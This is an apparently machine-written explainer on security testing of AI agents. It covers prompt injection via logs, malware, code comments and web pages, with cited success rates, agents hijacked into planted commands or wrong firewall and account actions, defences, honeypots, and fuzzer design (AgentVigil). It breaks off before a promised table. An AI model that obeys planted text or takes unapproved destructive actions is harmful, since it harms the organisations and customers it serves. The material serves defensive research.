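# Security testing of AI agents: fuzzing, sandbox tests and red teaming of agents and the messages between them

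## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to attack one?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on the results. A tool may search a mailbox, edit source code or block a network address. Security testers want to know whether an outsider can make the agent use its tools for the outsider's purposes, usually by planting text that the model will read. The problem is worst for agents that do security work themselves, such as sorting alerts or patching software, because attackers write much of what these agents read, including phishing emails, malicious files and odd login names in logs.

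### The agent loop

Take an agent that sorts security alerts. Its software first assembles one long text, the context. This holds a system prompt in which the developer sets out the job, a description of each tool, and the user's request, for example to rate a new alert and close it if it is harmless. Then the loop starts:

1. The model reads the context and produces text, which is either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a request that the surrounding software run a named function with certain arguments, such as a log search for one login name.
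2. The software parses the call, perhaps checks it against some rules, and runs the function. The model itself runs nothing.
3. The software adds the result to the context.
4. The model reads the longer context and produces its next call, or an answer that ends the run.

The trace is the ordered record of calls, arguments and results in one run. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) divide the loop into eight stages in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, a review of 274 papers. They note that simple agents skip some stages, such as planning and the model's review of its own output. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the software keeps between runs and adds to later contexts.

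An agent reads the result of each step before taking the next, so an attacker who shapes one tool result can also shape later decisions. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes a loop in which a manipulated input changes a decision, the agent acts on that decision by using a tool to change a file or database, and the agent later reads that file or database as fact.

### Why a model can take data for an instruction

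Everything in the context reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The software tags each part with its role (system, user or tool output), but the tags are in the same sequence as the text they label. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over user messages, and user messages over tool output.

Older software handles this problem better. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A badly written web form lets a visitor type a database command where a name should go, and the database runs it. Programmers fix this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database cannot run the input, whatever it contains. A language model has no separate slot for input. It predicts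 the next token from all the text so far, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

Prompt injection is text written so that a model treats it as an instruction. It is direct if the attacker addresses the agent, and indirect if the text sits in data that the agent reads. In David C's example of indirect injection, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden sentence telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" and lists the theft of a user's data and the download of malicious code as typical harms.

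In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for role confusion in models' internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then tested it on user-style text inside a tool-output tag, where an indirect injection would appear. For four open-weight models, the average probability the classifier gave to this text coming from the user was 76% to 88%.

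The measure also predicted whether attacks on an agent would succeed. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a secret file while it summarised a web page. The success rate rose from 2% when the planted command registered least as user text to 70% when it registered most.

A model does not necessarily obey text it misattributes. In a separate test, plain fake user commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against every model but one. Ye and colleagues think the models had simply learned to recognise familiar attacks, because success rose to between 56% and 70% once they added forged reasoning in the target model's style. When they reworded such forgeries to remove the style but keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. The explanation seems plausible, though the internal measurements cover only four mid-sized models.

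Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can do damage even when the agent follows no outside instruction, for instance as an argument in a tool call. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, describe attackers who falsify evidence instead of giving orders. An intruder who fills a log with entries that look like routine maintenance might get an agent to close the alert.

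### Where an attacker's text gets in

A plain chatbot has one attack path, from the user's message to the model's reply (*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, 2026), while an agent has at least six.

- User input. Anyone who can type to the agent can try a direct injection.
- Tool results. These include web pages, emails, log lines, files in a code repository and replies from outside services. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) traces an incident back to the exact line of program code whose call brought the malicious data in.
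- Memory. A planted note can lie unused and take effect weeks later, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). The attacker may not need permission to write to the store: Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA that got malicious records into an agent's memory through ordinary queries.
- Tool descriptions. The model picks tools by reading what their suppliers wrote about them. Many outside tools arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external services.
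- Installed extensions. A "skill", for example, is a package of standing instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user adds to an agent.
- Other agents' messages. These travel over an inter-agent channel, meaning any path by which one agent's output reaches another: a message, a shared file, a shared memory or a protocol.

Researchers have studied these entry points unevenly. Of the 74 attack papers that Shahriar and colleagues could sort by entry point, 42 (56.8%) used the user query or the system prompt, 24 used tool responses and only 5 used messages between agents. Among 25 papers that built benchmarks, 14 covered tool responses, one covered persistent memory and none covered messages between agents. Shahriar and colleagues suspect that researchers favor prompts for convenience, since attacking one requires no tools, memory or second agent, so a small number of papers on an entry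 point is weak evidence that it is safe.

### An example: four agents in a security team

Suppose a company hands its incident handling to four agents. They divide the work according to the usual order of incident response, and Shahriar and colleagues found research systems for each kind of work.

| Agent | What it reads | What an outsider can write there | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts from monitoring software | Login names, web addresses, email subjects and file names that the alert copies | Set a priority, close an alert, pass it on |
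| Investigation | The triage summary, logs, suspicious emails and files, public web pages | Emails, files, web pages and many log fields | Search logs, open files, fetch pages, write a report |
| Repair | The investigation report, the company's code, third-party packages, public bug reports | Packages and bug reports | Edit a copy of the code, run tests, propose a fix |
| Response | Reports from the other agents, a list of machines and accounts | Nothing directly | Block addresses, disable accounts, disconnect machines, install the fix |

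All four also read and write a shared memory of past cases. The response agent can block an address on its own, but a person must approve its other actions. Some human approval is normal in this field. Shahriar and colleagues counted 35 defensive systems and found only 5 that work from start to finish with little or no human approval, compared with 39 of 47 offensive systems.

Outsiders cannot write directly to the agent with the most dangerous tools, but attackers could still influence it indirectly, because it receives reports from agents that regularly read attackers' text.

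### What a threat model has to state

A pipeline's security can only be judged against a specific attacker. A threat model describes that attacker by setting out which inputs they control, what they can see, how often they can try, and what they want. It should also say what they cannot touch.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, consider an attacker who controls a single document that the agent reads during a legitimate task. The attacker knows roughly what the task is and which fields the tool accepts, and wants the agent to put protected personal details into those fields. The attacker has no access to the model's weights, the tool's code or any password. In tests with invented profiles and five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models, the agents included protected details in 40 of the 90 sessions whose instructions restricted the use of those details. The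 team recorded the proposed tool calls but sent no data, so the tests did not demonstrate a completed theft.

An attacker's or tester's access to a system is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box means access to inputs and outputs only. Grey-box adds some view of the inside, such as the trace or the system prompt, and white-box means full access to the code or the model's weights. Most published attacks need little access. Of the 77 papers in Shahriar and colleagues' survey that state the attacker's access, 51.9% assume a black-box attacker and another 27.3% assume no access to the model at all.

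For the invented company, it is reasonable to assume an attacker on the internet who can send email and attempt logins. The attacker cannot read the agents' reports but can tell when the company blocks an address. They have almost unlimited tries, since every failed login may raise a new alert. They might want to get one alert closed, or to have the response agent block an important customer. Each goal needs its own test, because an agent that resists one attack may still fail against the other.

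### Three failures that need separate tests

If the intruder plants a sentence in a login name and the triage agent closes the alert, the model has made the wrong decision. The software carried out the model's request exactly, and the trace contains the evidence.

Now suppose the investigation agent behaves correctly and copies a strange file name from an alert into a log search. The search tool then pastes that name unchecked into a system command, and part of the name runs as code on the company's server. The surrounding software has handled the model's output unsafely, so a better model would not help much.

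In the remaining case, the triage agent does nothing harmful itself. Its summary repeats the intruder's sentence, the investigation agent quotes the summary in its report, and the response agent acts on the report because it trusts the investigation agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this trust between agents as a separate layer of the attack surface. Testing each agent alone can miss the attack, because the damage appears two steps away from the agent that read the intruder's sentence.

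In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a list for agents, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025). The three cases correspond roughly to the entries that TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes as "agent goal hijack", "unexpected code execution" and "insecure inter-agent communication". The cases can overlap. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* notes that indirect injection or a poisoned memory can cause the trouble between agents, so a single attack may need several fixes.

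### Fuzzing, sandbox tests and red teaming

Fuzzing is automated testing with many varied inputs, where the results of each run guide the choice of the next input. A fuzzer starts with an input called a seed and applies changes called mutations. For the triage agent, a seed could be an ordinary alert with a planted sentence, and a mutation could reword the sentence or move it to another field. Fuzzers for conventional software often look for crashes, which are easy to spot. A hijacked agent usually keeps running normally, so the tester needs an oracle, a rule or program that decides whether a run counts as a successful attack. For example, the rule could be that an attack succeeds if the agent closes an alert that it should have passed on.

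A sandbox test runs the agent where it can do no real harm and records what it does. The word "sandbox" has two meanings. It can mean a test environment, the simulated or copied data and tools with which the agent works. A well-known example is AgentDojo, which Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page describes as a set of simple settings, such as an office workspace or a travel-booking app, where tools return malicious data. "Sandbox" can also mean the container, virtual machine or network rules that isolate the agent's actions from everything else.

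A test environment does not always contain the agent being tested. Shahriar and colleagues report that OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, has been criticized for leaving the agent unrestricted browser access during attacks, which makes real harm possible. They also describe SandboxEval, which uses 51 test cases to examine the security of the execution environment itself.

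In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker and pursue a stated harmful goal. (Security staff also use the term for break-in tests of ordinary networks, some of which agents now carry out; here the agent is the target.) An attack is adaptive if the attackers know the defence and adjust to it. In a large recent public competition run by the testing company Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 indirect injection attempts against 13 models and succeeded against every model at least once (Dziemian, 2026). The organisers also wanted to know whether an attack could stay hidden, because users tend to see only an agent's final response (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026). Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker reached the goal. The two shares can differ widely, since an attacker with thousands of tries may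 eventually succeed in every scenario even though most single attempts fail.

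## How are agents that do security work attacked?

An agent that does security work reads hostile text all day because its job is to study what attackers do, while an office assistant reads it only occasionally, when it receives a malicious email or opens a malicious web page.

Attackers need no extra step to get instructions to a security agent. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) notes that a single request can carry both an intrusion attempt and a sentence telling the model to overlook it, and the defender's software will store the two together. Attackers often don't need an account, because error messages usually quote the input that caused them. According to *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), this lets anyone whose input makes a program fail write to its logs.

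### What one login name can do

Take the company with four agents again. An intruder types a sentence where a login name should go. The login fails, the monitoring software raises an alert, and the alert carries the sentence into the triage agent's context. Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference, lists four things an attacker can gain this way. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's alerts.)

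- Suppressed detections. The triage agent accepts the sentence as an explanation for the failed login and closes the alert.
- Decoy investigations. The sentence blames a harmless program, and the investigation agent spends its run on that program.
- Denial of analysis. The text makes the model refuse the task or break it off, so nobody learns what the intruder did.
- Tool calls that the attacker directs. The sentence names the address of an important customer, and the response agent blocks it.

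Attackers have already put text into malware to manipulate the AI models that analyse it. Security Arsenal (2026) relays a finding by the security company ESET that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, added text about forbidden subjects, including nuclear weapons, to malware aimed at a target in Ukraine so that an AI model would refuse to analyse the file. Nakajima, in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, cites an earlier malware sample in which the company Check Point found an instruction to report the file as clean. It is unclear whether either text ever fooled a defender.

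An intruder's text has to pass through logging software before it reaches an agent, and that software cuts long fields short, renames fields and changes their format. Seymour therefore catalogued which attacker-controlled fields get through a production log system, then tested whether text in each field reached the agents and steered them. Many laboratory tests bypass the logging software. Pandey and Bhujang, for example, generated their log entries and put them straight into the prompt. They acknowledge that the clutter of real logs could make attacks either easier or harder.

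### Wrong labels and missing details

Pandey and Bhujang gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, three jobs that a triage agent might do: label a log entry, summarise it, and recommend a response. Each test condition had 200 entries. Of these, 120 were malicious, and the pair added attack text to one attacker-controlled field in each. They used four classes of text:

- Direct override: an order to disregard earlier instructions.
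- Persona hijack: a claim to come from someone with authority, such as an administrator who has already cleared the entry.
- Context manipulation: an imitation of the prompt's own layout, such as a fake end-of-log marker with a finished verdict after it.
- Obfuscated payload: an order made to look like encoded data.

They tried each class against four set-ups. In the first, the model received the bare entries. In the second, the software wrapped each field in tags, and the system prompt declared the contents untrusted. The third added a filter that removes suspicious keywords. The fourth kept the tags without the filter and limited the model to a small set of prepared answers. Four classes, four set-ups and three jobs make 48 conditions. An attack succeeded if the model labelled it benign, left it out of the summary or played it down, or recommended no action. The success rate in each condition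 is the share of the 120 malicious entries for which this happened.

Direct overrides changed no labels in any set-up, and obfuscated text failed at every job. Under persona hijacks with no defence, the model labelled 68% of the malicious entries benign. Context manipulation spoiled 96% of undefended summaries. The spoiled summaries usually left out the attack or softened it and rarely called an entry benign, so a monitor that checks only for wrong labels would miss nearly all of them.

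Pandey and Bhujang report that the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with prepared answers. But this average includes the obfuscated text that never worked, which a competent attacker would drop, so the table below shows only the most successful class of attack in each case.

| Job | No defence | Tagged fields | Tags and keyword filter | Tags and prepared answers |
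|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

The defences look weaker against an attacker who picks the best class, and the keyword filter does about as well as, or better than, the prepared answers. The larger rates each have a margin of error of 7 to 9 points. Forcing the model to choose from a short list does not help much if the attacker's text has already changed how the model interprets the evidence.

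The pair also built a simulated analyst from older published findings. It predicted that direct overrides would get 92% of malicious entries labelled benign when no defence was in place, but the real figure was zero. Attack results for one generation of models can be badly wrong for the next, so the gpt-4o-mini results may not hold for newer models either.

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher attack success rates for three production models. Its benchmark has 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial, and covers four attack goals: hiding activity, raising false alarms, leaking information and taking over the output. Without defences, attack success averaged 83.4% across the models, with a peak of 88.2%. The researchers also split attack texts across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry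 at a time would find only fragments while the model read them together. These split attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time.

Karanjai and colleagues then combined an input filter, a stricter prompt and output checks. Together these cut attack success by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still worked. That may be enough for an intruder who can repeat the attack by creating a new log entry with every failed login.

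At the other end, *The blind sentinel*, a self-published test by Emerging Evaluations Project, found that attacks on a log summariser succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%) across five open models and nine conditions. The studies differ in attack text, defences and definition of success, so their averages cannot be combined into a general attack success rate for triage agents.

### Cover stories

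Pandey and Bhujang fixed their attack text in advance, whereas Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, let the attacker try again after each failure. Canale simulated a large cloud provider based on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. Gemini models decided which alerts a human analyst should see, with instructions in the prompt to treat every field as untrusted data.

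Fixed strings led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to close only one extra case and Gemini 4 to close none. Canale then had another model write text for the fields an intruder legitimately controls, such as a program's file path or the stated reason for a request. The attacking model received only the verdict and could revise its text. Flash-Lite closed 22% of the targeted cases at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 17% at the first attempt and no more within four attempts.

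The Gemini 4 result covers only 24 cases and leaves out four attacks that Gemini 4 had closed without any injection. Flash-Lite, the weaker model, had closed 19 of 46 attacks without one, so an intruder facing it often needed no injection. A real intruder would also have to guess the verdict, for instance by watching whether the company blocks their address.

The successful texts were cover stories, not orders to the model. One example is a claim that an engineering team had authorised a debugging program for an urgent fix. An instruction to treat log fields as data does not stop these stories or other falsified evidence. The persona hijacks in Pandey and Bhujang's test worked partly in the same way. Checking such a claim requires a source the intruder cannot write to, such as the engineering team's list of approved work.

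Canale's remedy was to limit what the model could decide. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close other alerts only if it stated a confidence of at least 90%. Over three simulated two-day periods, the pipeline detected 127 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's answer, and Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25. It dismissed four attacks in three new periods, so the first result was partly luck.

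The retrying attacker also targeted seven of the attacks that did depend on the model and failed to hide any of them. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each intrusion had raised another alert that the attacker's text could not reach. The most useful result for the invented company seems to be that one convincing login name will not hide every alert when a single intrusion raises them on several machines and accounts. However, the whole test took place in a simulation with unusually complete logs, and real companies' logs often have gaps.

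### Hidden evidence in forensic investigations

The investigation agent's job is harder than the triage agent's because it may have to examine a machine that the intruder already controls. Nakajima, an incident responder at the Japanese company NTT DATA, connected an agent to Velociraptor, a forensic tool that can inspect many machines and run commands on them. The intruder had left a scheduled task (a Windows entry that starts a program at set times) with attack text in its settings. The text began with punctuation that seemed to end the tool's result, so that the model would not treat the rest as evidence.

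Nakajima got the agent to report that it had found no threat, to blame a legitimate browser-update task, and to run the intruder's program with Velociraptor's high privileges. In the last case, the agent could also reach Linux machines connected to the same tool. The injected text first asked the agent to open a file as part of the investigation, because a direct order to run a program was more likely to look like an injection.

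Numbers are available only for the first harm, hiding evidence. Nakajima tested four models with four versions of the analyst's request, from a detailed task with a strict output format (A) to a casual question (D), and ran each combination 50 times. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack hid the evidence.

| Analyst's request | gpt-oss-120B | qwen3-235B | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | gemini-2.5-flash |
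|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strict format | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| C | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| D: casual | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The result depended heavily on the analyst's wording. The same model with the same tool went from 0% to 100% when the analyst asked for a concise evaluation instead of a structured report. Qwen3-235B was also the model Nakajima chose for the demonstrations, partly because an organisation can run it on its own machines and keep sensitive evidence in-house.

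Nakajima concludes that a strict output format reduces attack success to about 0% for all models, although gpt-oss-120B still failed in 6 of 50 runs. I would rely on the format less than he does.

Unlike the casual request, the strict one also sets out steps and names signs of trouble to look for. The planted text was meant to produce a fixed sentence as the reply, and the strict format has no place for one, so an attacker who guessed the format could write text to fit it. With Pandey and Bhujang's prepared answers, persona hijacks still caused a third of malicious entries to be mislabeled, which is another reason for caution.

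Nakajima also recommends restricting the agent's permissions. Velociraptor has an investigator role that cannot run arbitrary commands, which prevents the third kind of harm. The role does not prevent hidden evidence or false leads, because the agent needs no special permission to write a wrong report. Nakajima's last safeguard is a human who checks each response for the right format, suspicious commands and unexpected content. The reviewer could easily miss that a report leaves something out unless they also look at the raw evidence.

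### Comments that vouch for bad code

The repair agent reads code, including comments, which are notes for human readers that have no effect when the program runs. A conventional code scanner can ignore comments, but a language model reads them along with the rest of the code.

*ALIBI* (2026) tests this weakness with an attacker who contributes a new feature to a C or C++ project. The feature contains a real null-pointer dereference, a flaw in which the program tries to use a memory address that may be empty. The attacker adds comments with made-up but plausible evidence that the code is safe, and an automated system tailors them to the code and the detector. Language models and conventional scanners both commonly look for this flaw, so a company could run both and treat any disagreement as a warning.

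*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) covers agents that review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A reviewer normally explains why it rejected a change, and a hostile contributor can use that explanation to prepare the next attempt.

Attackers can also plant instructions for coding agents in a repository's files. Shah cites a 2025 test called AIShellJack, in which such instructions succeeded up to 84% of the time. Shah also describes a real incident in which attackers slipped a prompt into the editor extension of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The prompt told the AI to delete cloud storage and shut down servers.

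### From wrong conclusions to harmful actions

A wrong label or report causes harm when someone relies on it, and a careful analyst may catch the error first. An agent that can change a firewall may do damage before anyone looks. Nguyen calls this kind of attack actuator hijacking, where text in a log leads an autonomous security system to carry out a harmful privileged action. An attacker without access to the security system can do this by causing activity that it logs.

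Nguyen tested a real detection and response system in which a model read logs and could change firewall rules. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in three of eight scenarios. In one, the system blocked its own network gateway. Nguyen then added a check in front of the tools that required every argument of a privileged action to come from a trusted field that ordinary software had extracted from the log, never from the model's free-text reasoning. With this check, no attack succeeded in any of the eight scenarios.

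Eight tests are a small sample, since a defence that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all eight about 10% of the time if the tests were independent. Nguyen also used only one model and one deployment. The principle is still sensible. In the invented company, it would stop the response agent from blocking an address that appears only in a sentence inside a login name. It might not help if the intruder can forge the trusted field, for example by sending traffic that falsely gives a customer's address as the sender.

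Shah's benchmark gives a better idea of how much models differ. Shah put 32 attack texts into cloud logs and related records and asked eight models to debug the services concerned, five times per text. The system prompt allowed the agents to fix problems, but the test software intercepted their commands before they ran. The benchmark measures the share of each model's 160 runs in which the first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one.

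| Model | Ran the planted command |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |

With an added instruction to report findings without carrying out any fix, every model except Llama ran the planted command in less than 2% of runs. Llama still ran it in 30%. Llama was unsafe even without an attacker, since it ran dangerous commands in 44% of runs on harmless logs when it was free to fix things.

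Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but in 19.4% of runs it issued another command that Shah's pattern-matching rule classed as dangerous. It issued no such commands in 50 runs on harmless logs, so the hostile logs probably influenced it. Sonnet also flagged the injection in 71.9% of runs, so noticing an attack and staying unaffected by it are evidently different abilities.

Commercial filters from Microsoft and Google, and an open-source classifier, each caught at most one of the 32 texts inside the logs, although they caught the same texts when Shah presented them without the logs. A planted repair instruction looks like normal operations when it is surrounded by timestamps and error codes. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run networks, builds on the same idea with fake management approvals, fake emergencies and altered repair manuals.

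Agents with these powers also make mistakes that are not caused by planted commands. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. The agents could disconnect machines, block internet domains and reset accounts while the attacker kept advancing. The share of incidents with at least one wrong containment action ranged from 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 82.5% for GPT-5.2. The agents usually acted without first fetching trusted evidence about the machine or account concerned.

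Every incident contained injected text, so Barnes's figures do not show how the agents behave without it. But Barnes also measured injection directly, by checking whether a tool call used a name that appeared only in the injected text. Injected text that suited the situation succeeded in 15% to 25% of incidents, and blunt orders succeeded in 0% to 7%. Wrong actions were far more common than successful injections, so an attacker may only need to make a customer look suspicious to get them blocked.

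Shah therefore proposes giving the agent only the tools it needs, having a person confirm every change, and checking commands before they run. In the invented company, the weak point is address blocking, which the response agent can do without approval.

### Penetration-testing agents

A penetration-testing agent attacks a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It routinely runs commands and reads replies from machines that may be hostile. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) argues that safeguards built for chatbots fit such agents poorly. Those safeguards rest on four assumptions that don't hold for these agents: a human supervises, there is only one exchange, the input is trusted, and the output is only text.

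In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) attacked an agent built with CAI, an open framework for building security agents. The agent first asked a web server for basic information and received an ordinary reply. It then fetched the full page, which contained a claim that it was vulnerable and an encoded command presented as evidence. The agent decoded the command to see what it did and prepared to run it. The command would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine, but the researchers stopped the run first. The sequence took about 20 seconds. The attack worked even though CAI had marked the server's reply as data.

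The page's claim fit the agent's job. A penetration tester is supposed to find and test vulnerabilities, so an instruction to test one looks like part of the assignment.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning claim 100% success across 14 attack variants, meaning that every variant worked at least once. They tried each variant ten times, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 70% for instructions hidden in comments to 100% for the most direct attacks.

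Their defence has four layers:

1. The agent works inside a container, so that a hijacked agent has a harder time reaching the tester's own machine.
2. The tool that fetches web pages looks for known injection patterns and labels outside content as data.
3. The software blocks the agent from writing scripts that decode and run hidden commands.
4. Pattern checks and a second AI model examine inputs, and further checks block suspicious outgoing commands.

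With these in place, none of 140 attempts succeeded, and the checks added about 12 milliseconds of delay. However, the attempts used the same 14 variants, and one of the filters looks for a phrase that appears in the attack texts. The result shows that the fix stops known attacks, but not whether it would stop new ones. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the defence fragile.

Mayoral-Vilches also has a stake in the outcome because he works for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and benefits if customers believe the tool is now safe. Rynning, who works at Oracle, found the original flaw and reported it to the project. The company deserves credit for disclosing the flaw, but someone outside it should test the fix. The pair's broader conclusion, that current security agents are unsafe in hostile environments without such defences, is based on a single framework.

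### Traps for attacking agents

A defender's server can hijack a criminal's agent, just as a hostile server can hijack a tester's. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, a system that uses decoy services to place prompt injections in the replies an attacking agent receives. These injections can disrupt the agent or turn the attack back on its operator.

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) used injection to find out whether such agents exist. They set up honeypots, decoy machines that exist only to be attacked, on ten internet addresses and hid instructions in the login banner, in files and in the output of common commands. A language model might follow these instructions, which a simple attack script would ignore. They also used response time to help tell models from people, because their own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds.

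In about three months, the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible AI agents. In one session, the replies took more than ten seconds, which suggests that a human was playing along. The count is also out of date and excludes any agent that resisted the injection.

That last gap is probably growing. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models and build the surrounding software to resist prompt injection. When a company's triage agent and an intruder's agent use the same model, that training will protect both.

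A prompt can also help agents avoid traps. The prompt for *Rouxii*, a penetration-testing agent, lists signs of a honeypot. According to *Say Shibboleth*, the agent identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases with these hints and 19% without them.

Some defenders have therefore moved from planted instructions to ordinary deception. *Rouxii* (2026) describes earlier traps by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, including fake credentials and endless loops. The traps reportedly protected all eleven machines in a test, and most of the traps needed no prompt injection. *AgentTrap* (2026) gives the attacking agent false feedback about its progress. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that advanced agents gradually recognise fixed decoys and return to the real target, so its system builds new decoys as the agent explores. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that no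 agent exploited the real target in AgentSnare's test, which allowed three tries at each of 15 tasks.

Such results can overstate the effect of deception, because defenders who set up decoys often repair real weaknesses at the same time, and the repairs alone might have stopped the agent. *Optional Traps* (2026) therefore compares a repaired system with one that has the same repairs plus decoys, including a fake password that raises an alarm when someone uses it. The decoys contain no hidden instructions, so they do not depend on how a particular model responds to prompt injection.

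## How does a fuzzer find text that hijacks an agent?

People wrote most of the attack texts in the tests described so far. A fuzzer automates the search for such texts and keeps a pool of promising ones to build on. Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) credits one fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 open-source projects.

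### The classical loop

Suppose a tester wants to find flaws in a program that opens image files. A conventional grey-box fuzzer works like this:

1. Start with a few valid images as seeds.
2. Choose a seed and mutate it, for instance by changing or deleting random bytes.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. Score the run. A crash is a finding. If there is no crash, check whether the run reached a branch of the code that no earlier input had reached. (A branch is one of the paths the program can take at a decision point.)
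5. Keep the mutated image as a new seed if it reached a new branch, otherwise discard it, and return to step 2.

The last step makes the search much better than guessing. An image that gets past the program's first check is a better starting point for getting past the second, even if it has not yet crashed the program. A simple black-box fuzzer cannot see which branches the program takes, so it lacks this guidance.

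### Why the loop fails on agents

Random byte changes turn an English sentence into noise, which a model will ignore. An instruction in correct English can also fail, because developers train models to resist instructions unrelated to the user's task.

Branch coverage also loses most of its meaning. The software around the model is a fairly short loop that handles every tool call in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent may run the same code when it reads a file and when it overwrites one, because the choice between the two happens inside the neural network. A fuzzer that kept only inputs reaching new code would soon run out of new code and discard almost everything. (Branch coverage is still useful for fuzzers that look for flaws in the surrounding software itself.)

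The third difficulty is scoring the texts, because an agent's oracle reports only whether the attacker reached the goal. If the first fifty texts fail, the fuzzer can't tell which of them came close. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) warns that such sparse feedback can reduce fuzzing to a random search.

Agents are also slow and expensive to test because each run takes many model calls. Zhang and colleagues allowed only 20 to 100 runs per search, so their fuzzer had to get a lot of information from each one.

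### AgentVigil: better seeds and a scoring rule

AgentVigil is a black-box fuzzer. The attacker can plant text in outside data, such as a product review, and can run the agent on tasks similar to the victim's. For each task, the attacker learns only whether the attack succeeded.

The seeds are attack templates that Wang and colleagues collected from earlier research and online sources, or wrote from experience. Each template has blanks for the name of the model, the user's task and the attacker's goal, so it can be used in many scenarios. A small helper model, GPT-4o-mini, mutates the templates by shortening, expanding or rephrasing one, combining two, or writing a new one in a similar style. AgentVigil picks among these five mutations at random.

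The scoring rule gets more out of the yes-or-no feedback by testing each new template on many scenarios at once:

score = (successes ÷ scenarios tested) + b × (new successes ÷ scenarios tested)

A new success is a success in a scenario where no earlier template had succeeded, and b sets how much new successes add to the score. Suppose two templates are each tested on 20 scenarios, with b set to 1. The first succeeds eight times, but none of these successes are new, so it scores 0.40. The second succeeds six times, and four of these successes are new, so it scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. AgentVigil ranks the second template higher because it seems to exploit a different weakness.

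Choosing the next template to mutate involves a trade-off. If the fuzzer always takes the highest score, it may spend the whole budget on variants of one idea. AgentVigil records which template came from which in a family tree. Whenever it adds a template, it also adds one visit to each of that template's ancestors. It then picks the template with the highest value of

priority = score + c × √( log(V + 1) ÷ (v + ε) )

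where v is the template's own number of visits, V is the total for all templates, c sets the weight of exploration, and ε keeps the denominator above zero. Suppose V is 19, c is 0.2 and ε is small enough to ignore. A template with a score of 0.50 and nine visits gets a priority of about 0.62. One with a score of 0.35 and a single visit gets about 0.70, so AgentVigil tries the less explored one next. Wang and colleagues call this a method based on Monte Carlo tree search, though it is a light version, because it compares all templates directly and does not work its way down the tree.

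The researchers tested AgentVigil on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and on VWA-adv, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attack template in the set worked.

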